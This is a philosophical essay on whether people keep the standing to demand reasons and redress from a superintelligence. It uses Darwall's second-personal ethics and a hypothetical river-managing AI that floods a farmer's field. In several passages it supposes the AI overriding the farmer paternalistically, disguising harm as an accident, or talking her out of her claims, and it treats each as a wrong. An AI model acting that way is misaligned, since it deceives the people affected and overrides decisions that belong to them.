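# Human Standing to Demand Reasons and Redress from a Superintelligence

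## What it means to have standing to make a demand

In moral philosophy, a person has standing when she has the authority to make a particular demand of a particular agent. A tenant has standing to demand that her landlord fix the boiler, but a passer-by does not, even if he is right that it needs fixing. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that all persons have an equal basic standing toward one another, simply as persons, and that moral obligation rests on it. He developed the theory for relations between human beings. It also bears on whether people would keep that standing toward a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, if the system foresaw every demand and settled it before anyone spoke.

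Suppose a superintelligence manages a river. One night the water rises, and the system floods a field belonging to a farmer named Ana to keep the river from reaching a town. By the time she wakes, it has paid her $40,000 for the loss and sent her its reasons. If the sum is fair and the reasons are good, what could she still demand?

At first sight, there is quite a lot she could do. She could dispute the sum, object to the reasons and expect a reply, or insist that the system wake her next time. If she thinks it wronged her, she could want an apology and decide whether to forgive it. She could also send the money back and tell the system that it owes her nothing. But a good enough predictor would have foreseen all of this, and the message on her phone might already contain the reply to her objection, a promise to ring next time and an apology. In that case she seems to have nothing left to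 do, but whether that is true depends on what a demand is.

### A foot on someone's toes

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains the idea with an example in which one person is standing on another's foot. Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, calls them Arnold and Bella. Bella has two different ways of giving Arnold a reason to get off her foot.

Bella can get Arnold, who is standing on her foot, to see that she is in pain and hope for sympathy. If he feels it, he regards her pain as a bad state of the world that there is reason to end. That reason is not specific to Arnold, since a bystander who could move his boot would have it too. Bella does not even need to speak to him, because it would be enough for him to notice her wince. Schaab points out that if Arnold could reduce the total number of trodden feet in the world by staying put, this kind of reasoning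 would favour doing so.

She can instead tell him to get off her foot. She then makes a claim on him as the person whose foot it is, and she may also speak as a member of the moral community, the people who hold one another to rules like this one. Her demand is about what Arnold is doing to her, not about how many feet are being stepped on worldwide. He can take the demand as valid only if he accepts that she has the authority to make it, and he must then also accept that she has grounds for complaint if he doesn't move. Darwall calls the reason she gives him a second-personal reason, meaning a reason to act that exists only because someone has the authority to demand the act.

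The third character in Darwall's discussion matters most for Ana. He never steps on anyone's feet, and he treats the rule against it as the weightiest rule there is. But he denies that anybody has the authority to demand his compliance, so he thinks he is answerable to nobody for it, not even to God. Although this man's conduct is perfect, Darwall thinks he does not respect other people as persons, because he recognises no authority of theirs over what he does. A river system could be the same. It could pay every farmer in full and explain itself every time out of devotion to a rule about paying and explaining, without holding that any farmer was entitled to either. From her kitchen, Ana could not tell this system from one that recognised her entitlement.

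### Four notions that define one another

Darwall sets out the theory as four definitions. In slightly simplified form they run as follows.

- **Authority.** Bella has authority over Arnold if, and only if, he has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands and is answerable to her for complying.
- **Answerability.** Arnold is answerable to Bella if, and only if, she has the authority to make some valid demand of him, which gives him a second-personal reason to comply.
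- **Valid demand.** A demand is valid when it lies within Bella's authority to make it of Arnold, so that he has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to her for doing so.
- **Second-personal reason.** Such a reason consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with authority over the agent, to whom he answers for complying.

Each definition uses the others, and Darwall intends this. *The Moral Standpoint* (Pauer-Studer, 2010) quotes his phrase for it, "an interdefinable circle". Removing any one notion shows how the others depend on it. If Arnold answers to nobody for where he puts his feet, Bella may inform him about her toes or plead with him, but it is hard to see what her authority over him could amount to. If she has no authority, "get off" is just a loud noise that he may find it prudent to heed. If her demand gives him no reason to move beyond the reasons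 he had from her pain, it makes no difference that she is the one entitled to make it, and her wince would have given him the same reasons.

The notion of answerability needs the most care in Ana's case. It means being bound to give one's reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, and to respond to that person's judgement of those reasons. A government office that posts its reasons on a website but reads no replies hasn't answered to the people it informs.

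Darwall takes this circle of definitions to be a discovery about morality, not a trick. It implies that no premises that leave these notions out can entail a conclusion that contains them. For example, the fact that flooding Ana's field saved a town and made the world better does not entail anything about who had authority over the field or what the system owes her. Darwall does not think this rules out theories that judge acts by their outcomes, but their defenders have to start from people's authority to make claims on one another and argue from there that good outcomes are what people may demand.

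### Requests, threats and advice

"Tell me why you flooded my field." From Ana, the same seven words could be a demand or any of three other things.

Schaber (2014), in *Demanding Something*, argues that a request leaves you free to refuse, whereas a demand puts you under an obligation. If a colleague asks for help with a paper, you have a reason to help, but if you refuse, she may be disappointed in you without being entitled to blame you. If a head of department writes that she expects you to examine students next Tuesday at two, you are obliged to do it, even if her letter is friendly and contains no threat. Schaber therefore disagrees with the philosopher of language John Searle, who thought that requests and demands differ only in strength, and the friendly letter seems to support Schaber's view. Requests do still create reasons, which Lewis, in a doctoral thesis on Darwall's theory,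 calls discretionary. In *from the second person*, an interview with 3:AM, Darwall says that being asked a question by the interviewer gave him at least some reason to answer.

Ana's words could be a threat, if she means that she will wreck the sluice gates unless she hears something. Schaber's thief resembles someone making a demand because he wants money and leaves his victim no option. But he wouldn't think that a victim who refused had done anything morally wrong, though he would be angry and might shoot. Darwall illustrates the difference with a sergeant who reminds a private that disobedience can be punished with detention. She gives him notice of a sanction if she has the authority to impose detention, but coerces him if she lacks it and says the same thing to get her way. The detention would be just as unpleasant in either case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart marked the difference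 by distinguishing what obligates a person from what merely obliges him. Darwall adds that respect for law is nothing like a boxer's respect for his opponent's left jab.

Or Ana might be advising the system that farmers cooperate better with river managers who explain themselves. This could be true and useful, but if the system ignored it, its only mistake would be ignoring a good tip. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, reports Darwall's example of an expert in Chinese cooking. You will make a better dinner if you do whatever the expert tells you, so you have excellent reason to listen. But no amount of expertise gives him the authority to insist, and you don't wrong him if you ignore his instructions.

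Ana's sentence is a demand because she addresses it to the system and presents what she asks for as something the system owes her. If she has the authority she assumes, silence would wrong her. In a 2006 interview, Darwall (2006), in *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, lists what anyone who makes such a claim takes for granted, beginning with her own authority to address it and the distinctive reason it gives the other party. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, a commentary on Darwall's book, uses his term "felicity conditions" for such presuppositions of a demand, and says that when they fail, the speaker has tried to give a second-personal reason but has not succeeded.

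### From an order to equal authority

One condition for making a demand is that you credit the other party with what Darwall calls second-personal competence: the capacity to make demands, recognise them as valid and guide one's conduct by them. It makes no sense to hold someone to account for ignoring a reason that he couldn't have appreciated even when somebody pointed it out. By contrast, I can sensibly advise you to take your medicine, just saying "Trust me" as the adviser does in Darwall's example, without supposing that you could ever see the point of it.

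Darwall tries to derive equality from this, even in a very unequal relation. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, and he has no authority to give her orders. She holds him responsible for doing them, which means that she would blame him if he refused without an excuse. Blame includes the thought that he ought to be able to see for himself that he is at fault, so she must suppose that he can make the demand of himself and hold himself to it. They already share that authority. She must also suppose that ordering him differs from bullying him, and that if she had no rank and threatened him with detention, she would violate a standing that he has against her. Her special authority as a sergeant therefore presupposes an authority that both of them have as free and rational agents. Darwall concludes that any genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it, in a way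 consistent with their equal authority as persons. He makes the same argument against theologies on which only God can put people under an obligation.

The argument is ingenious, and it is plausible that the private can hold himself to account. It is harder to grant that he can therefore hold the sergeant to account, because that step depends on the thought about bullying, and a really brutal sergeant might deny that there is any difference. The argument also has a gap in Ana's case, because it starts from someone who addresses a demand. A system that only acted, paid and explained, and never required anything of anybody, would not have made the presupposition that is supposed to commit it. In practice, though, a river manager could hardly avoid making demands. The first time it ordered drivers off a road and treated those who ignored the order as in the wrong, it would be in the sergeant's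 position.

On Darwall's account, the system's vastly greater intelligence does not give it more authority. Couto (2014) explains in *Reactive Attitudes, Disdain and the Second-Person Standpoint* that Darwall treats competence as what John Rawls called a range property, which everyone within the range has equally, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. Ana may be slow to follow an argument about flood hydraulics while the system thinks much further ahead, but if she can make a claim and recognise one, she is within the range, and nobody in it ranks above her.

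It is less clear whether an AI system would qualify. Couto reports that Darwall requires some empathy as well as the ability to follow rules, and nobody knows how to test a machine for empathy. Ana's river manager is hypothetical, so we can suppose that it understands her claims and can act on them as claims.

### Demands that nobody voices

Bella spoke up, but Ana was asleep. This difference is the weak spot in Darwall's theory, and several critics have focused on it. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* traces the problem to two of his central claims: that addressing someone gives him reasons he would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way.

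The sergeant's order to fall in creates a duty that her troops did not have before. But Arnold had a duty to get off Bella's foot before she told him to, just as slave owners wronged even those slaves who were too frightened to protest. Bella's demand therefore creates no new duty. Schaber thinks that such demands merely make an existing duty explicit, much as one can make it explicit that the earth is round, and he calls them "normatively inert".

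Ana seems to lose either way. If duties exist only once someone voices them, a system that always acts before people speak never has any duties to them. When it floods the field and pays before anyone has spoken, the 40,000 dollars is a gift. Darwall himself, following the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, distinguishes a favour, which goes beyond what we have the authority to expect of others, from treatment that we may claim as our due. If duties exist only once voiced, everything Ana ever got from the system would be a favour. But if duties exist before anyone voices them, her voice seems unnecessary, and a system that did its duty unasked would have taken nothing from her by making her demands superfluous.

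Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, holds that moral demands are already in force before anyone makes them, and that blame and complaint presuppose them. On his view, the duty depends on Bella's authority to demand, which she has whether or not she uses it. In an essay on Fichte in the same journal issue as Schaber's paper, Darwall makes the point about rights. Bella's right exists even if she never claims it, but it would not exist if she had no authority to claim it.

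He argues for this from waiver, the power of the person to whom someone owes a duty to cancel it. Suppose Bella tells Arnold that he is welcome to stand on her foot. Her permission changes his reasons. If it can remove a reason he had not to stand there, that reason must have existed before she spoke, and she must have had control over it. She has no such control over her pain, which giving permission doesn't stop.

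Schaab defends the same answer against the philosophers R. Jay Wallace and Ariel Zylberman, who call the objection the "Problem of Antecedence". On their rival view, people's claims on one another are basic and need no authority behind them. Schaab replies that Darwall makes duties depend on what people can legitimately demand, not on whatever they happen to demand. One could then object that the standard for legitimate demands, rather than anyone's authority to make them, explains the duties. Schaab answers that the relevant standards belong to the practice of making demands, roughly as the presuppositions of the sergeant's order belong to ordering, so Darwall is not relying on a morality from outside that practice.

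Schaber would not be satisfied. He thinks that Darwall has the explanation backwards, and that Bella may demand that Arnold move because he has a duty to move. He also points out that "the moral community", which supposedly issues these silent demands, never does anything. Both objections have some force, and it isn't obvious that Schaab's reply answers them. But the dispute matters less for Ana than it might appear, because everyone in it agrees that duties like Arnold's exist before anyone speaks.

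Schaber suggests that people have the authority to make demands because that authority is valuable to us. We don't want to live in a world where we can only hope that others won't hurt us. That is a sensible thing to want among human beings. But if a system reliably treated people well, hoping might be enough, and an authority based on its usefulness could weaken as it became less useful. Darwall avoids this problem because he denies that the desirability of having an authority can establish that anyone has it. This may seem too strict, but it keeps the authority from depending on how useful it is.

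Suppose that saving the town justified the flood but left the system owing compensation to Ana, the farmer who slept through it all. If Darwall is right about demands in force, the system owed her that compensation before she woke, and the payment settled a debt. Her silence did not release the system, because on Darwall's account a person has to address someone to give them consent or release. Her neighbours could protest on her behalf, since any member of the moral community can object to a wrong, but only Ana could choose whether to forgive the system or waive the payment. Darwall also remarks that a victim who finds a sincere expression of regret in the culprit's diary has not found an apology, since an apology has to be addressed to someone who can accept or refuse it. So a system that logged its regrets in an internal file would not have apologised to Ana, however early it did so.

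A spoken demand still matters. Stern reports that Darwall, replying to the suggestion that a demand adds nothing to the wrong of treading on someone's foot, argues that violating a legitimate demand also disregards the authority behind it, which is a further wrong beyond the injury. Presumably this disregard is clearest when the victim has just told the person to move and the person doesn't.

### What anticipation might take away

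Anticipation here means predicting a demand and meeting it before anyone makes it. It might remove four things that are easily confused: the standing to make the demand, the occasion to use that standing, the skill to use it, and the effect of using it. The following sections use cases from ethics, theology, medicine, law and recent AI incidents to test whether anticipation removes each one. "Erosion" refers only to the loss of standing itself.

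Ana would lose her standing if the system no longer owed her anything that she could claim as hers. A fair payment discharges only her claim for this field and this flood, and leaves her with the same authority to make demands about next year's flood. If demands hold even when no one utters them, it is hard to see how speed alone could erode standing, so the claim that it does needs further argument.

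The occasion to make a demand is much easier to lose. If the money always arrives first, Ana may go thirty years without having to ask for it. Her rights are intact, but someone who agrees with the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg that claiming gives rights their special moral significance will still think this a serious matter.

A farmer's demand may have no effect, either because the system ignores her or because it has already done everything she asks. Darwall distinguishes authority *de jure*, which a person genuinely has, from authority *de facto*, which exists where people treat it as genuine. If the farmer's complaints go unread, she has lost her *de facto* authority but still has authority *de jure*, which is what makes the neglect a wrong.

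People who never have to state a grievance or pick apart an official explanation may get worse at both. While Ana stays within the range that Darwall describes, being out of practice doesn't reduce her standing, any more than being a poor speaker would. But her standing rests on her capacity to make and recognise claims. If disuse eroded that capacity, in her or more likely in people who had grown up never needing it, they would lose standing as well as skill.

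## Parents, a grown daughter and the claim to know better

Small children are the most familiar example of people whose protests others may overrule. They have little of the capacity on which Darwall bases standing, and their parents know much better than they do what is good for them. A superintelligence would know better than any adult. Whether it may overrule adults as parents overrule small children depends on whether parents have that right because they know more or because the child lacks that capacity.

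### The broccoli

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, considers a daughter at two ages. While she is small, her parents may insist that she eat something healthy even though she objects. They should treat her objection as information, since it suggests that she will find the meal unpleasant and that forcing the issue might do harm in the long run. But they may give little or no weight to the bare fact that she has said no. (Darwall allows that acting as if a child already had standing can help her to acquire it.)

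The daughter comes home in middle age and turns down the broccoli. Darwall thinks her wishes should now decide what she eats, and that it would be wrong for her parents even to keep urging her to eat it.

Darwall argues that parents who nag their grown daughter until she eats wrong her even if they are right that she will be better off. This can't be explained just by the fact that adults usually know what suits them and hate being pushed around. Darwall accepts that autonomy plays a part in an adult's well-being, but he supposes that the parents have already weighed her independence against her diet. He thinks their conclusion would almost certainly be mistaken. Even if it were correct, their reasoning would contain "one or two thoughts too many", because they have treated her dinner as a question for them to work out.

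He distinguishes between autonomy as a benefit and autonomy as a demand. For the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, running your own life has value only so far as it brings you pleasure. John Stuart Mill seems to have thought that it is also itself part of happiness. On either view autonomy is a benefit, and someone who knew enough could calculate that on this occasion the daughter would gain more from eating the vegetables than she would lose by giving in. If autonomy is a demand, she has the authority to require her parents to leave the choice to her, whatever the result of that calculation.

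As with Bella's foot, the demand is about what the parents themselves do, not the total amount of autonomy in the world. Even if interfering with one person's choices would shock someone else into no longer interfering with a third person's, the first person's demand would still give you a reason to leave her alone.

If the daughter argued that she would be healthier and happier choosing for herself, she would be asking her parents to judge the matter, and they could reject her argument, whereas telling them to back off claims the decision as hers. Darwall compares her special position as the victim to John Locke's view that anyone may punish a wrong, but only the victim or the victim's representatives can exact compensation.

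Darwall credits the philosopher Seana Shiffrin with identifying what is most troubling about paternalism. In Shiffrin's view, the paternalist sets himself up as another person's trustee and puts his judgement in place of theirs, and so fails to respect them as an equal. She finds this more troubling than the fact that he restricts their freedom for their own good. If Shiffrin is right, having better judgement is no defence. It may even make things worse, since a trustee who is nearly always right will be tempted to take over more often.

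The river system flooded Ana's field for the town's sake, not hers, so the flooding was not paternalistic. But the payment could have been. Suppose the system had predicted that she would spend the $40,000 on a tractor she didn't need, and had locked the money in a pension for her instead. She might well end up richer, but the system would have made a decision that was hers to make, because the money was redress for her field.

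### What a better judge is better at

The parents in Darwall's example are not much wiser than their grown daughter, and perhaps that is the real reason they should leave her alone. A superintelligence might be further ahead of her now than her parents were when she was two. The objection is that every adult would then be like a small child compared with it. Adults may feel sure that this is wrong, but their confidence doesn't answer the objection, because small children feel sure of themselves too.

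Darwall's comparison of reasons for belief with reasons for action is helpful here, though he doesn't discuss superintelligence. If a neighbour tells Ana that the bridge is out, his word gives her a reason to believe it, but that reason depends on how reliable he is. If she has just driven across the bridge, she can discard that reason. Darwall thinks every reason for belief that one person gives another is open to correction in this way, because beliefs have to fit a world independent of both people.

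A demand about what somebody does is different. When the daughter tells her parents to let her choose, she isn't making a claim about nutrition, so they can't dismiss what she says for being a poor judge of it. Similarly, the river system may disregard Ana's opinion that the water would have gone down by itself, since it has much better data. But her claim to compensation depends on whose field the system flooded, and its skill at forecasting doesn't settle that.

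This reply has two limits. Darwall says that even when someone's ends have poor support, other people have *some* reason not to interfere with them, but the prospect of a drowned town could easily outweigh that reason. The reply also rests on the unargued assumption that Ana can make claims in a way that a toddler can't. A better version of the objection would be that toddlers may have a little of this ability, adults more, and a superintelligence so much that the difference between Ana and a toddler hardly counts.

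Some philosophers doubt that children's lesser capacity fully explains why we may treat them paternalistically. They think we may treat a person at the beginning of life more paternalistically than a person in the middle of it, even if the two have the same general psychological attributes. On that view, an adult would not acquire the status of a child just because a superintelligence was cleverer. But most of the argument about equal standing concerns capacity.

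### A line or a scale

The range property that Darwall borrows from Rawls works like a driving licence. Everyone who passes the test has the same right to use the road, and a racing driver doesn't get priority at junctions for being more skilled. If the right increased with skill, she would have more of it than a nervous retired man, and he would have more than someone who passed the test last week.

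If standing depends on meeting a minimum capacity to reason, the arrival of a superintelligence changes little, just as the retired man doesn't lose his licence when a better driver turns up. But the minimum can look arbitrary. If the capacity to reason matters enough to separate adults from toddlers, why should further differences in it stop mattering once a person has met the minimum?

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, defends range properties against such worries. He points out that we can have moral reasons to look only at whether people fall within the range without denying that they differ inside it. He also holds that a person's moral or political status is socially constructed, and that it ought to depend on being within the range and not directly on the capacities that vary. This requires an attitude he calls "opacity respect", which means that once people have enough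 of the relevant capacities, you do not look inside to see how much more they have.

We do sometimes assess one another's capacities, as when we choose a doctor or a tennis partner. The philosopher Christopher Nathan has raised the worry that Carter's account would forbid such everyday assessments. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) responds by distinguishing two accounts. On the first, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. On the second, individuals owe it to one another too, but only for their basic capacities as agents, while the state must also treat some less basic capacities as opaque. A system that managed a river for a whole region would be in a position much closer to the state's than to a tennis player's.

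Opacity would also be difficult for the system. To predict Ana's objection and write the reply in advance, it has to model how she thinks, including how well, so it can hardly avoid knowing that she is slow with hydraulics. It could keep that knowledge out of its decision about what it owes her, and use it only to write an explanation she can follow. *Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution* compares Carter's view with that of the philosopher Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, who, the chapter reports, sees equal respect as an act of recognising a particular individual. Ana might reasonably want some of both kinds of respect, since an explanation written for nobody in particular would be a poor answer to her.

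Carter's appeal to social construction is a little worrying, because a society that included superintelligences might construct status differently. He says that status *ought* to follow the range property, so his defence depends on why it ought to. Darwall's account offers one reason, which is that being much quicker at making and recognising claims does not excuse anyone from answering a slower party who can also make and recognise them.

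Defenders of a scale would reject this and let standing rise with the capacity itself. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009) sets out a version of this idea for violability, the degree to which others may permissibly sacrifice someone. He supposes that moral status rests on a single "base property", such as the capacity for autonomy. Some people are more reflective and self-controlled than others, so sacrificing them would be harder to justify. McMahan says he knows of nobody who holds this view, which is unsurprising, since it would give a philosopher with a flooded field a stronger complaint than Ana.

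Even if standing depended on a scale of capacity, Ana would have as much of it as before, because a superintelligence joining at the top would lower her rank but not her capacity. Her rank could matter if her claims competed with the system's own, for instance if it wanted her field for a data centre. It doesn't matter in the flood, where her claims compete with those of the townspeople, who are no cleverer than she is.

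### Beings of higher status than persons

There could also be more than one threshold. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose we agree that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it is the sole way to save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing an ordinary person. It might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person. Supra-persons could be equal among themselves, as we are, but above a second threshold.

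These numbers depend partly on his further assumptions that supra-persons live longer and have a much greater capacity for well-being. Someone could accept the numbers only because supra-persons have more to lose. That is a weaker claim than saying they have higher status, and it does not obviously apply to a computer system, which may have no well-being at all.

Allen Buchanan, whose paper on the subject McMahan quotes, doubts that any status is higher than that of persons. Among the capacities that give persons their status, he mentions practical rationality, taking part in practices of mutual accountability, and seeing oneself as an agent with lasting interests. Increasing these, he says, presumably produces "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". People already differ a good deal in these capacities, and we do not conclude that some people count for more than others.

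McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases, but he replies that enough enhancement might produce new capacities, just as self-consciousness presumably emerged from the abilities of our animal ancestors. He admits that it is hard to imagine a morally important capacity that we lack, but he offers two candidates. One is free will in the strong, libertarian sense, which many philosophers now think human beings don't have. The other is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which might serve moral agency better than empathy does.

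Neither strong free will nor the ability to feel Ana's distress from the inside would obviously help a superintelligence avoid her questions. If strong free will matters morally, presumably it makes agents more fully responsible for what they do, so a system that had it would be a better target for her demands than any human official. A system that felt her distress would understand it perfectly, but it could still reject her authority to demand answers, just as Arnold could have felt Bella's pain without accepting that she had any authority over where he put his feet.

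McMahan has another reason to doubt that we would share the top status with supra-persons. He finds the idea of a single threshold, with all human beings just above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true". It does look suspicious, but a belief can suit the people who hold it and still be correct, and McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, reports the philosopher David DeGrazia's claim that "post-persons", another name for such beings, would be as justified in thinking themselves above persons as persons are in thinking themselves above animals. Wilson points out that DeGrazia is assuming that what Buchanan calls the moral equality assumption is false. This is the assumption that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. If mutual accountability is the relevant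 characteristic, another important difference between the two cases is that a person could ask a post-person for reasons, while a monkey can't ask a person for them.

Even if higher status is possible, in McMahan's example it does not cancel anyone's claims. An ordinary person would still have a right not to be killed that it would take at least several hundred supra-persons to override, and all persons could still rank above all animals. Supra-persons would have stronger claims, so their claims would outweigh ours somewhat more often.

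The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that post-persons could permissibly use ordinary persons in lethal medical experiments, and that it would therefore be wrong to create them. As evidence, he cites rhesus monkeys, whose lives are probably worse because humans exist. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but disputes the comparison. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in ways that morality allows, whereas people often treat animals in ways that it doesn't, so the proper comparison is with monkeys in a world where humans never mistreat them. How those monkeys would fare depends on how much compensation morality requires for the harm it permits us to do to them, which Agar does not discuss.

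Douglas adds that even uncompensated harm might not make it wrong to create post-persons, because their lives could be good enough to outweigh it. He imagines a god-like observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals would be worse off, but it isn't clear that the observer ought to leave persons out. This may be right about whether to create post-persons, but it leaves open what they would owe the people already there.

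His point about compensation is more useful to Ana. Higher status might bring permission to harm somebody without removing the duty to answer for it. A general may be justified in sending a private on a mission that will probably kill him, but the private's family can still ask why. So even if a superintelligence were justified in flooding Ana's field for a smaller gain than a human manager would need, she could ask what the gain was and claim payment for the loss.

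Adults may come closest to the position of children in politics. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* starts from the common belief that cognitively normal adults may set up political institutions too complex for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. It then raises the possibility that, by the same reasoning, beings with far greater powers of coordination might have a right to replace our institutions with ones we couldn't use. That would be a severe loss, but exclusion from government doesn't remove every claim, since a ten-year-old who can't vote can still demand to know why his teacher kept him in after school.

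### The capacities Ana needs

Darwall gives no checklist for demanding reasons, but his account of what a claimant must be able to do suggests one. Ana needs to be able to:

1. recognise that an agent did something to her, and that it wasn't just bad weather;
2. tell what the agent owes her from what she would merely like;
3. address her demand to that agent in a form it can understand;
4. accept that others can make similar demands of her, and hold herself to them;
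5. follow the answer well enough to judge it.

A cleverer agent could interfere with the first by making the flood look like an accident. Ana would then not know she had reason to complain, but she would still have a claim, as a fraud victim does before discovering the fraud. The third should be easier with a superintelligence than with most officials, because it would understand her even if she explained herself badly.

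Ana's ability to tell what is owed from what is merely welcome, and to accept demands from others, depends on her, not on how she compares with anyone else. Her judgement could still suffer if she got used to thinking that the system always knew best. Darwall cites the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who defers to her husband in everything, and says that someone who gives her own wishes too little weight fails to respect herself. Such a person still has her authority but fails to use it. If the system deliberately talked Ana out of believing that she had any claims, it would wrong her again.

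The system's superiority could do real damage by making its answer too hard for Ana to follow. It might have chosen her field based on millions of simulations that no human could check. Most patients can't follow an anaesthetist's reasoning either, but they can ask what would have happened otherwise, or find a second anaesthetist. Ana could ask a hydrologist, or another AI system, to examine the explanation for her. But if nobody she could trust were able to tell a good explanation from a clever bad one, her judgement of the reasons would be worth very little. Answerability includes responding to that judgement, so the system might satisfy her while telling her almost nothing.

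This would make her demand much less effective, but it probably wouldn't remove her authority to make it. If Darwall is right that genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it, reasons that nobody can explain to Ana are first of all a problem for the system's authority over her field. One could object that this would be a terrible rule if it let a town drown because nobody could give a good explanation. But the main reason in her case is that the town was about to flood, which she can understand without knowing any hydraulics.

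### Hypocrisy and the animals

Ana might keep all these capacities and still lose standing through her own conduct. When a man who cheats on his taxes denounces his neighbour for the same thing, we naturally reply that he is in no position to talk. Some philosophers take this literally and hold that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. Adam Piovarchy draws on Darwall's notion of second-personal authority in discussing this idea.

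Humans are very vulnerable to this kind of charge. McMahan notes that people in the United States slaughter billions of animals a year, most of them after long periods of suffering, for what he considers a trivial difference in pleasure between meals with meat and meals without it. He says most people would also allow someone to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. If a superintelligence took a meat-eater's land for its own purposes, and she complained that it was using its superior power to get what it wanted, it could remind her of all this.

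The reminder would also be awkward for the system. If human treatment of animals is wrong because powerful beings may not sacrifice weaker ones for small gains, then what the system did to her is wrong for the same reason. If that treatment is not wrong, she is not a hypocrite and has forfeited nothing. The system would have to argue that people are to it as animals are to people, and it would again have to answer DeGrazia's comparison and the fact that people can ask for reasons. Darwall does not think a being's lack of full competence allows us to treat it as we like, and he says that we think we owe respect to animals too.

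This doesn't completely answer the charge. Someone who calls his accuser a hypocrite can admit that he did wrong and still deny that this person may blame him. But a person who loses the standing to blame can keep other claims. If thieves break into a burglar's house, his indignation may be hard to take seriously, but they still have to return his television. Ana could likewise lose the right to reproach the system and keep her right to the $40,000. It is less clear whether she could still demand its reasons. She probably could, since she needs them to work out whether the payment is fair, whatever she thinks of the system's character.

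Forfeiture would also apply to individuals, not to the whole species. Some people eat no meat, and others might admit they had been wrong about the pigs and change their ways. Any of them could blame the system on Ana's behalf. The system would also be open to the same charge unless it had moved the voles and hedgehogs out of her field before it let the water in.

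## God, a friendly superintelligence and demands that cannot be enforced

In the Book of Job, in the Hebrew Bible, Job has a grievance against God, whom he could never force to answer it. Job is rich and blameless. God points him out to an accuser in the heavenly court, who says Job is loyal only because he is rewarded for it, and God lets the accuser test him. Job loses his animals, his servants, his ten children and then his health. Three friends come to comfort him and end up arguing that he must have done something to deserve his suffering.

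Job insists that he has done nothing to deserve his suffering. He asks God to tell him the charge, in writing if possible, and wants to put his case in person and hear God's reply. He knows that God would win any trial of strength, and that there is no umpire above them both who could make God attend. His speeches differ from petitionary prayer, in which a person asks God for something that God may refuse, because Job thinks he has a case.

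God eventually speaks to Job out of a whirlwind, but mostly asks questions, such as where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and whether he can find prey for the lions or catch the sea monster Leviathan on a hook. Readers know about the accuser and the test from the opening chapters, but God never mentions them and Job never finds out. Job backs down. God then tells one of Job's friends that they have spoken wrongly about God and that Job has spoken rightly, and gives Job twice as much property as he had before. Job also has ten more children, though it is hard to see how they could compensate for the deaths of the first ten.

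Ana got her money and her reasons without asking for either. Job asked, and got a hearing and a great deal of property but no reasons. God's questions could mean that a creature so weak and ignorant has no business asking. But God also tells Job to brace himself and answer, which would be odd unless God supposed that Job could answer. One of Darwall's arguments starts from a similar thought.

### Pufendorf's God

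The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that the idea of moral obligation makes no sense without a divine lawgiver. Stern (2014), in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*, explains that Darwall responds by accepting that moral obligation involves commands, but arguing that even a God who commands must share authority with the people he commands.

Darwall's main example is Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist who thought that right and wrong exist only because God imposes them on the world. Pufendorf also thought that people owe God absolute obedience and that God owes them nothing.

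Pufendorf's view has trouble explaining why anyone ought to obey God. If the reason is God's power, people obey God as they would obey a gunman. If God's authority is legitimate, something must make it so, but Pufendorf holds that nothing is right or wrong until God has commanded it. Gottfried Leibniz objected that this was circular. The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth made a similar point against Thomas Hobbes, arguing that a law telling people to obey the lawmaker is unnecessary if they are already obliged to obey and does not bind them if they are not. The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez faced less difficulty because he thought acts could be good or bad before God commanded anything. Job could appeal to a standard of that kind, which Pufendorf's view rules out.

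Pufendorf did, however, distinguish between holding people answerable and merely coercing them. Darwall's argument, which Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, reconstructs in detail, goes roughly like this:

1. Coercion works on the will from outside, by fear. If someone obeys God only because he is afraid of hell, God has coerced him.
2. Holding someone answerable is different, even if the punishment is exactly the same, because the offender can see for himself that he deserves it.
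3. Someone who sees this blames himself, and so, like the private with his push-ups, holds himself to the demand. That takes authority.
4. So a God who holds people answerable must suppose that they have this authority.
5. They have it because they are free and rational, so everyone who is free and rational has it, and they can also make demands of one another. The authority to put people under an obligation does not belong to God alone.

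Lerm supports the second step with a point about Judgement Day. If God punished people only to improve their behaviour, it would be strange to wait until they had no behaviour left to improve. (Lerm also had trouble finding Darwall's quotations from Pufendorf in the English translations, but thinks the distinction is plausible whoever drew it.)

This is much the same argument as the one about the sergeant and the private, with God in the sergeant's place. Korsgaard defends a similar conclusion about military orders, arguing that an officer addresses a soldier as a person who happens to be a soldier.

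### Whether the conclusion follows

Stern accepts that if God's commands are legitimate, we must be able to blame ourselves and others for disobeying them. He denies that this makes us legislators alongside God. A driver who blames himself for speeding does not gain the right to set the speed limit. Anscombe had already dismissed the idea of making laws for oneself as absurd, comparing it to treating every decision you make as a vote that you would always win by one to nil.

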